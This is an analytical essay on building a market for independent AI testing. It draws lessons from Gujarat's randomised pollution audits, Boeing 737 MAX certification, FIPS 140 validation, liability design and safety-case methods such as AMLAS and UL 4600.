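*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator tested an alternative on 473 factories. They moved about half, chosen at random, to the new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings,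 usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The table shows how many readings for soot and dust fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
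| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded this limit, but the back-checks put the share at 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance from roughly 29 per cent of readings to 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

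The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones discharged less into the water. The effect on air pollution was not statistically significant, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this average reduction, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 per cent.

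Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Gujarat adopted a similar system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. Experts also recheck the auditors' work, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*.

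### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives should carry over, because an AI tester that wants repeat business is in the same position as a Gujarat auditor. Under the old system, auditors already had to meet qualification rules, could work for one factory for no more than three consecutive years, and could lose their licences. Those rules did not produce honest reports, and accrediting AI testers may not either if developers can still choose among them.

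The back-checks are harder to copy in AI testing. Two chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two competent, honest AI testers may disagree because they chose different scenarios or instructions. A back-check of an AI test would therefore need the same version of the system, the original test plan and complete logs. Even then, it would show only whether the tester had followed the plan, and someone else would have to judge whether the plan was good enough.

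Random checks also deter cheating less when each tester does only a few jobs. A Gujarat audit team could visit up to 15 factories a year. If each false report has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, a team that files 15 of them has only about a 4 per cent chance of escaping every check. At the same rate, an AI tester that files three false reports a year would have about a 50 per cent chance. A regulator would have to check nearly 70 per cent of the AI tester's reports to cut that to about 3 per cent.

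Random assignment and flat fees need many similar testers and fairly similar jobs. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can test both a language model's cyber skills and its advice to a grid engineer, and the second job may cost many times as much as the first. An independent body could still assign testers from a qualified group and set the fee for each type of job.

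Finally, the Gujarat regulator punished polluters. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the factories. More accurate reports about an AI system will change its maker's behaviour only if a regulator, buyer or court acts on them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Some regulators delegate checks to the manufacturer. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether designs meet its rules. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but Boeing still employs them.

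Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its system for delegating certification work to Boeing did not ensure that the company's representatives were independent enough.

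*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed because an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice. AirInsight, a trade site, quoted the committee's finding that several Boeing representatives had failed to give the FAA important safety information. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. A regulator's staff can therefore lose their independence too, even though the company does not pay them.

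The committee also criticised the decision to certify the MAX as a variant of an older aircraft. This encouraged Boeing's engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition rather than thoroughly examine how it would interact with other systems and the pilots. A special committee appointed by the transport secretary disagreed, reporting that experts did not think certification as a new type would have made the aircraft safer. Both committees wanted a broader review of how changes combine. AI developers face the same problem when they test only the part of a system that an update was meant to change.

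Delegation can still work for more routine checks. The FAA took over the final inspection of individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and of 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates, and their findings were similar. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing regained the authority to issue the certificates itself in July 2026. The trial resembled Gujarat's back-checks, except that Boeing knew which weeks were its own. It also covered finished aircraft of an approved design, which are much easier to check than a new design.

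### Which tests should governments run themselves?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly from high-risk industries, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could do security audits, review company procedures, and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

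This division makes sense, but it needs far more public staff than most governments have for this work. Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of them, as it does for nuclear safety and medicines. Public testers are also vulnerable to politics, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed.

### Four designs for a testing market

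The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) relies mainly on a private market. Its first step is to build a recognised profession, with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills testers need and, eventually, professional certification. The government decided not to start by accrediting testing firms because it judged the technical standards too immature. It also announced an £11 million fund for new testing methods. The plan should help customers find competent testers, but they can still choose a lenient one.

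Also in 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for their work. The conditions cover access to the model, bar payment that depends on the result, and require people with a financial interest in the developer to recuse themselves. They would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still refuse to rehire a tester after an unfavorable report.

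Two American proposals would take the choice of tester away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory fees and a fund that would choose among qualified testers, mainly on the quality of their test plans. The fund would pay testers for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found.

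| Design | Who selects the tester | Who pays | What a good result earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap | The customer | The customer | A more credible safety claim |
| AEF-1 | Usually the developer | Often the developer, but never according to the result | A more credible safety claim |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | A claim backed by an accredited auditor |
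| Compulsory fund | An independent committee | All companies covered by the law | Evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers |

If fees are voluntary, the developers with most to hide will not opt in unless customers or regulators insist. The compulsory fund avoids this problem but needs many institutions, including bodies to approve testers, certify their staff, validate their methods and settle disputes, and many of these do not exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues also work for organisations that provide or promote AI evaluation, and such a fund might pay those organisations. The basic arrangement has good precedents, though. Drug companies have paid fees for the FDA's reviews since 1992, and listed American companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

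The designs also differ over who sees the results. Under an ordinary contract, the developer has a lot of control over what the tester can publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun. They propose that the company and the oversight body get the full report, that a business using the model get the findings relevant to its own system, and that the public get a short statement of the result and its limits. A tester could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding data.

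### State laws and legal protection

American states have begun to create official testers, called independent verification organisations. California's law of September 2026 lets a state agency approve them but does not require any developer to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers' most advanced models from 2028. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

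Most of these measures focus on advanced models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that hospitals, schools and other users also need evidence about specific products in specific settings, as the grid company in the previous section did.

Legal protection can persuade companies to volunteer for tests, but it can also give them less reason to be careful. Suppose a product's faults would cause $5 million of expected damage. A certification test costs $1 million and leads to fixes that prevent $3 million of that damage. Spending another $1 million on conditions the test does not cover would prevent the remaining $2 million. A company that has to pay for the damage will do both, but a company whose certificate protects it from all claims will stop after the test.

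An early version of California's bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Connecticut's more limited law lets a verified company use its verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. Connecticut's approach is better if courts also hear evidence against the company, because an injured person could still show that the company knew about a fault the test had missed.

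Testers need some liability as well. One federal draft would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so a tester that carelessly skipped half the scenarios would owe the victims nothing. Unlimited liability would be impractical, since a firm that earns $200,000 from a test cannot pay for a $500 million accident. Capping liability at, say, ten times the fee would give testers a reason to be careful while keeping the amount low enough that an insurer might cover it. Testers that repeatedly do bad work should also lose their approval.

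### A simulated market for AI tests

Independent testers can still push developers in the wrong direction if they measure the wrong things. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this using a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers. An evaluator publishes scores, and journalists, investors and a regulator respond to them. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Language models make the organisations' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

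Each AI model has six abilities, such as coding, reasoning and safety, and each test weights them differently. Developers see their scores but not the exact weights, and they adjust their spending as they learn what raises a score. Customers' satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities and on what they need. The main outcome is the gap between a test score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that test.

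In a simplified example with two abilities, a model scores 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for safety. A test that gives coding 80 per cent of the weight produces an overall score of 0.82, but the score is only 0.70 for customers who value the two equally, a gap of 0.12.

Dave and colleagues varied only whether the evaluator published the test questions and weights. Withholding them narrowed the gap for most tests but widened it for a few, because the private versions gave the abilities different weights. In the example above, a private test that gave coding 60 per cent of the weight would reduce the gap to 0.04, while one that gave it 90 per cent would increase the gap to 0.16. A secret test can stop developers from memorising the answers and still measure the wrong abilities.

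The simulation is useful for generating hypotheses, but not for predicting what real companies will do. Dave and colleagues chose the abilities, the customers' needs and the scoring rules by hand, and these choices partly determine the gap. They also did not test what happens when a developer pays the evaluator, so the Gujarat experiment is much better evidence on that question.

### How federal purchasing created a testing market

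Encryption is a long-running example of government demand creating a market for private testers. FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information must use modules validated against this standard. The government treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

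NIST and its Canadian partner have run the validation programme for cryptographic modules since 1995. A manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the government. Officials review the report and issue the certificate. Manufacturers who want federal customers have a reason to pay for testing, and other customers can buy the same validated products. In an early survey of 164 modules, NIST found that laboratories had discovered security flaws in about half.

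The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory here, as in Gujarat's old system, but laboratories have less room to be lenient. Officials review every report, and much of the testing has exact answers because a given message and key must produce a particular output. No formula gives the right answer for a pedestrian detector, so a purchasing rule for AI would need stronger protection against lenient testers.

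The programme is also slow and expensive. Laboratory fees are often tens of thousands of dollars or more, and manufacturers have sometimes waited over a year for the government's review. Changes to security code can require further validation, so an agency may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a corrected version still awaiting validation.

Validation does not catch everything. In 2017 Nemec and colleagues showed that certified chips made by Infineon could generate encryption keys weak enough for attackers to break. Estonia had to replace the security certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

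### Which government tool fits which failure

Purchasing is only one of the tools governments can use, and each suits a different failure in the market for testing.

| Tool | Problem it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | Harm to people who neither bought nor sold the system | Adds cost even where firms already test well |
| Purchasing rules | Firms' reluctance to adopt a common method first | Affects only firms that want government customers |
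| Grants | Too little spending on shared test sites, data and methods | May pay for facilities that few firms use |
| Accreditation | Buyers' inability to judge a tester's competence | A competent tester can still be lenient |
| Liability and insurance rules | Firms' ability to leave others with the cost of accidents | Work poorly when fault is hard to prove |
| Shared incident data | Buyers' inability to see rare failures | Firms may leave incidents out |

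Shared incident data may be the cheapest of these. The haulage company in the first section drove only 10 million miles a year, too few to tell the safer driving system from the more dangerous one. If 30 such companies used the same system and pooled their records, they would cover 300 million miles a year and could expect about 3 deaths with the safer system or 15 with the other. A regulator would still need to check the reports, as the Cruise case showed.

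Some tools work better together. For example, accreditation gives buyers more useful information if someone other than the developer assigns the tester, and shared incident data would help insurers set prices.

### The case against official checkpoints

Critics of compulsory testing argue that it favours large companies, which can spread the fixed cost over more sales and send more people to the committees that write the tests, as they do in the EU. Large companies may also support strict rules partly because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Worries about large companies' influence over testing helped turn politicians against the proposed network of health AI laboratories.

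Fees that rise with revenue would reduce the burden on small firms, and public test sites would help them with the remaining costs. Exempting low-risk products would help more. None of these measures would stop large companies from dominating the committees, so governments would also have to pay for small firms, users and independent researchers to take part.

Official tests can also lag behind the technology. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies release new models about every two months on average. At that rate, a company could release five models between annual audits, and a review as slow as some FIPS 140 validations would approve models that their developers had already replaced. Slow reviews can also do harm by delaying safer versions.

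Regulators could let developers release changes within limits agreed in advance, as the FDA does for some medical software, and reserve full review for larger changes. They could also update test questions without rewriting the law. These arrangements would speed up routine updates but would not help much with a new kind of system for which nobody has a reliable test. A regulator then has to choose between delaying the product and allowing limited use under close monitoring.

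The most serious objection is that a certificate can make people less careful. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a mortgage-backed security to another rating agency if the first refused to give it the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. Airlines likewise trusted the certified 737 MAX. A hospital might skip its own trial of a certified sepsis alert, even though the alert could perform much worse with its patients.

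Preventing developers from choosing their own tester would address the problem with the rating agencies, but not the one with the hospital. To address the hospital problem, the certificate would have to state which version was tested, on which patients and under what conditions, and expire after a set time. A regulator could also publish how often the products each tester approved later failed. But a busy hospital manager may notice only that the product passed, so for high-risk uses the purchasing rules should require a local trial as well as the certificate.

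## What a common method could contain

A hospital may need to run its own trial of a sepsis alert that is already certified, because some evidence about an AI system holds only locally. A common testing method has to separate this evidence from evidence that holds wherever the system is used. The table shows how the six approaches described so far deal with the same seven questions.

| | Aircraft (EASA, FAA) | Driverless vehicles (UN rules) | Medical AI (FDA) | Defence (Pentagon) | NIST drafts | EU AI Act |
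|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | The model with its input and output processing, then the installed software | The whole driving system and the maker's safety management | A device for a stated medical use | The model, then the equipment with its crew | Whatever the evaluator chooses | A high-risk AI system or safety component |
| Stated conditions | Operational design domain | Operational design domain | Intended use and patients | Mission, terrain and enemy | Chosen by the evaluator | Intended purpose and setting |
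| Evidence required | Data records, learning assurance and test results | Safety case with simulation, track and road tests | Usually a comparison with an earlier device | Developmental and operational tests | A documented evaluation and its uncertainty | Technical file on risks, data, accuracy and oversight |
| Pass mark | Depends on the worst effect of a failure | At least as safe as a competent, careful driver | Usually "substantially equivalent" | Contract specification and mission needs | None | "Appropriate" accuracy, with thresholds the maker sets |
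| Independent check | Aviation authority | National approval authority | FDA, except for exempt software | Military testers, with some oversight by the Pentagon's test office | None required | Notified body for some products, the maker for others |
| Updates | Model stays fixed in service, and changes need new analysis | Still under negotiation for retrained models | Agreed change plan or new submission | New tests for each version | Report says how long results should hold | New assessment for substantial changes, unless planned from the start |
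| Monitoring | Recordings for safety monitoring and investigations | Reports on critical events and trends | Varies between hospitals | Recommended, but methods are immature | Little detail so far | Maker collects data and reports serious incidents |

### What recurs and what should differ

In nearly every column, someone has to state what the system is, where it will operate and what evidence supports it. Shared methods would help most with updates and monitoring, where the answers are weakest.

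Industries have mostly added AI guidance to their existing safety standards. For road vehicles, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers keep the ordinary development cycle but assign AI-related safety requirements to a separate "AI system" within the design. Makers of medical devices have had a similar supplement to their risk-management standard since June 2026, although it does not cover large language models or other generative AI (ISO, 2026). A common method could therefore supply shared evidence to support each industry's rules, which would be much easier to agree on than a single replacement for all of them.

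The pass marks differ for better reasons, starting with how much risk people will tolerate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains where aviation's target comes from. A catastrophic failure should not happen in the whole life of an aircraft type, which is 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes, so the rate must be no worse than about 10^−9 per hour. A target of one-tenth the current death rate on American roads would be much looser. It would allow about one death per billion miles, or about 3 × 10^−8 per hour at 30 miles an hour. But the public may not accept it. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although ten times as many people die in traffic there. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could end up 100 or even 1,000 times better than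 human drivers, which is close to aviation's or stricter.

Testing cannot determine which target is right. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

The evidence needed to show that a system is safe also depends on the human's role. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) analyses an emergency-braking system for a car with a driver. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Braking unnecessarily, for example because the software mistakes a traffic cone for a person, is less severe, but the driver can do nothing about it. In a driverless car, nobody can brake when the software misses a pedestrian, so the same miss rate is harder to justify.

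Ethics limits the choice of trial. Swedish researchers could randomly assign women to AI-supported screening because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups. A randomised trial that involved driving cars at pedestrians would be unethical, so car makers depend on dummies, simulators and records of ordinary driving. A common method would need to allow different kinds of trial in different fields, because requiring randomised trials would make it unusable for cars, and accepting simulation everywhere would set too low a standard for medicine.

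### Tools that work across industries

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
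2. Requirements: turn these into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box the model draws around a person is at most 10 per cent larger than necessary.
3. Data: specify, collect and check separate data for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. Learning: train the model and try it on the internal test data.
5. Verification: test the model on data that had no influence on its training, and prove properties mathematically where possible.
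6. Deployment: install the model in the real system, test it again and plan the monitoring.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a template argument that developers fill in with their own evidence, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Regulators or experts in the field have to provide the acceptable level of risk. The method also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

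*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of AMLAS that include a sepsis-treatment adviser, a wildfire alert and software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. British defence and health bodies have also used AMLAS in their guidance. Deploying the prostate software revealed a hazard that its designers had not foreseen, in which the software identified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map.

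Borg and colleagues believe that theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside the York group. They built their braking system, SMIRK, in a simulator and restricted it to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for these easy conditions, the safety case needed 34 items, from data sets to test logs. One requirement was that SMIRK miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. They adapted such targets from earlier research rather than calculating them from an acceptable number of deaths. Paterson and colleagues accept that it remains an open question which precise metrics to choose, how to justify the data requirements, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

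A requirement such as "Always detect pedestrians" is hard to test partly because it refers to people, while a neural network receives pixels. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), a paper by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes using other AI models to connect the two. A language model would turn English requirements into precise statements for engineers to confirm. A model trained on images and text would then check whether the test pictures cover the required conditions and whether live video meets the requirement. This is a research proposal, and the checking model could miss the same things as the model it checks.

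UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, applies to the whole product. The maker must write a safety case covering a long list of topics, such as sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. An independent assessor must review the case, but the standard sets no particular tests or maximum accident rate. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI that acts in the physical world, cites the third edition. NHTSA's withdrawn AV STEP programme could have drawn on the standard. A company could use AMLAS for the machine-learning part of a UL 4600 safety case.

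The international bodies ISO and IEC start from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Their *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how far the AI can affect a safety function, from A1, where it makes automated decisions within that function, to D, where the AI cannot affect the function. The technology class describes whether engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety methods, which is fully possible in class I, partly possible in class II and impossible in class III.

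*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this scheme to refuelling ships with hydrogen. The AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so operators can act early. If the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn, a separate conventional system shuts everything down, whatever the AI predicts. That puts the AI at level D, where existing safety measures are enough even if nobody can fully review the model. The tests used data from an experimental channel, not a ship.

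*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for workplace safety and standardisation, objected to the scheme before it was published because the scheme ignores the actual risk from the whole system. An AI that stops a garage door and one that shuts down a chemical plant could get the same level. This is a sound objection to using the scheme to set pass marks, but the scheme can still help developers choose their methods.

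TR 5469's successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the requirements as a supplement to existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the new document will also cover how security threats affect safety. TS 22440 is not finished, so it has no record of use. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still called TS 22440 a committee draft in October. For now, developers have only TR 5469, which Germany, Denmark and Australia have adopted as a national document.

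### One person detector in three machines

In an invented example, a company sells a model that finds people in camera images. Its customers are a maker of driverless cars, a maker of robots that carry supplies around hospitals, and an army that wants supply trucks without drivers. The company prepares one evidence package for all of them:

- The data record covers 600,000 labelled images. It lists where and when the company collected them, who checked the labels and which groups are missing, such as people in camouflage.
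- The test set contains 10,000 encounters with people, which an outside laboratory withholds from the developers. The model missed four people, three of whom were lying on the ground. Allowing for chance, its miss rate on similar encounters is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.
- The robustness tests add fog, glare, dust and blur in steps until the model no longer meets its target. Customers can compare that point with the worst conditions they expect, as Paterson and colleagues suggest for fog.
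- The runtime monitor raises a flag when an image looks unlike the training data. The company reports how many unfamiliar scenes it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.
- The change log shows what changed in each version and which tests the company repeated. Each new version has to meet limits set beforehand, as in the FDA's change control plans.

Customers have to repeat some tests with their own cameras and processors, because either can change the results. Each customer then needs a separate safety argument. The table uses a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for all three machines. The backup sensor is lidar on the car and the truck, and a laser safety scanner on the robot.

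| For one machine in one year | Driverless car | Hospital robot | Military truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a person is in its path | 1,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| People the model misses | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Share of these that the backup sensor also misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Collisions | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Share of collisions that kill | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths | One in 1,000 years | One in 200,000 years | One in 200 years |
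| Highest acceptable rate | One in 5,000 years | One in 100,000 years | One in 50 years |

The robot's model misses 50 times as many people as the car's, yet the robot passes and the car fails.

The car maker wants to claim that its cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Human drivers cause one death in 5,000 car-years, assuming 20,000 miles a year and one death per 100 million miles. The driverless car would cause five over the same period. To reach a tenth of the human rate, the maker would need a miss rate of 1 in 50,000. By the 3/p rule, showing that would take about 150,000 encounters without a miss. The maker could also improve the lidar or keep the cars off streets with many pedestrians, but it would need evidence for those measures too. The car slows down if the monitor flags a problem.

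The robot maker claims that the robot will almost never touch anyone, and that any contact will be gentle. This argument depends mostly on the robot's low speed and on the scanner, which stops it when anything is too close. The model mainly helps the robot steer around people early, so its role is close to ISO/IEC's usage level D. But the maker has to show that the scanner and the model do not fail together. The scanner sweeps a flat plane just above the floor, so it would detect a fallen patient, whom the model might miss, but its beam could pass under the raised footrest of a wheelchair. A trial on one ward, perhaps planned with NIST's TEVV-Athlon, could test for such cases. If the monitor raises a flag, the robot can stop, which would delay it by a few seconds.

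The army claims that the truck saves more lives than it takes. The army accepts a higher death rate because enemy attacks kill the driver of an ordinary truck about once in 50 truck-years. The driverless truck passes on the shared test results. But the data record lists camouflage as a gap, so the army stages 1,000 encounters with soldiers in camouflage, and the model misses 50. If everyone the truck met were that hard to see, it would kill someone about every four years. The army could restrict it to roads closed to people on foot. Stopping at every flag could leave a convoy exposed to attack, so a remote driver might have to take over instead.

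The truck also changes who is at risk, because fewer soldiers would die in ambushes but it could hit civilians. The company's evidence about its model cannot show whether that trade-off is acceptable.

### Confirmation bias and other criticisms

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, think that AI assurance often goes wrong before testing starts. They report in a 2025 paper that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The faults were instead in the requirements or the hazard analysis behind them, as with the single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX. A developer who concentrates on testing a model against its specification may therefore overlook the greater danger of a flawed specification. The person detector met its limit of 1 in 1,000 and was still not safe enough for the car. This pattern may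 not fully apply to neural networks, which are much harder to check than aircraft software.

Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise evaluators for drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly, around the algorithm, and leaving out its users, its updates and the organisation that runs it. For general-purpose models, they suggest examining some representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones as well as the worst imaginable. They say that widely used methods, such as having people try to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence because no accepted theory connects what the testers measured with how the system will behave in use.

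The more general objection to safety cases is that someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance.

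Assurance 2.0 requires the writers of a safety case to record doubts, called defeaters, beside the claims they could undermine. For the hospital robot, one defeater would be that both the scanner and the model miss raised footrests. The writers must either refute it with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and later reviewers can see how they dealt with it. Someone can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

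Assessors should also ask how much each piece of evidence ought to change their minds, because many easy tests can be weaker evidence than one hard test. Suppose an assessor thinks the car's detector is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe detector would pass a daylight test 99 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the assessor should be only 52 per cent sure that the detector is safe. Passing 20 independent tests of this kind would raise that to only about 87 per cent. If a safe detector would also pass a night-time test 99 per cent of the time, but an unsafe one only 5 per cent of the time, a single pass would raise the assessor's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent.

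Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion. That standard is demanding for a system that operates on city streets, and a project team may meet it only because they failed to imagine a problem. People outside the project should therefore write some of the defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. This advice comes from long experience with critical systems, and an experiment could test it fairly cheaply. Researchers could plant ten known flaws in a safety case, ask half of a group of reviewers to write defeaters, and count how many flaws each half found.

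### Different schools, different meanings

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a substantive disagreement about AI testing, between a "dependability" perspective and a "trustworthiness" one. Engineers who favour dependability trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can stop it. Those who favour trustworthiness try to make the AI itself reliable through training, testing and internal safeguards. The dependability approach suits the hospital robot well but the driverless car only partly, because a guard that watches for pedestrians has to recognise them and probably needs machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both approaches.

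The two approaches also lead to different views of a clean test record. If assessors know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors can expect about 10n more failure-free hours if studying the design has made them 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults. A product that needs 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year would then need 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, and its record in that year would support the prediction for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can get such confidence from the design of a neural network, which is a good reason to put a conventional guard around it where possible.

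Other disagreements come from the words themselves.

| Word | Usual meaning in safety engineering | Common meaning in AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not harm people or its surroundings | Protection against a wide range of harms, often including misuse |
| Trustworthiness | Much the same as dependability | The means of making AI safe |
| Validation | Checking that a system suits its real use | Choosing between versions of a model with a separate set of data |
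| Confidence | How sure an assessor is that a claim is true | The score a model gives its own answer |
| Model | A simplified description of how something works | The trained network |

TR 5469 alone uses "risk" in two senses. Functional safety risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, while organisational risk is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. The chance that a hospital robot delivers linen late is a risk only in the organisational sense. A manager and a safety engineer who both report that "risk is low" may therefore have checked different things.

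*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that safety engineers could use test results from AI agents as evidence about a larger system. These tests can measure how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it asks for confirmation first and whether a person can interrupt it.

Standards committees could settle more of the vocabulary by having people from different schools assess the same few systems and publish their full reports. For the person detector, the assessors would distinguish verification from validation. For a sepsis alert, they would distinguish the data used to tune the model from a check that it helps patients. For a language model in a power-grid control room, they would distinguish safety from security, because an out-of-date instrument reading can cause bad advice without an attacker, while a forged reading requires one.

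If one team then called the detector "validated" and another did not, the committee could ask each team what it would allow a buyer to do with the detector. Different answers would show that the teams had made different findings, which need different names. Part 3 of TS 22440 would be a natural place to publish these cases, because it will consist of worked examples and is still a draft.
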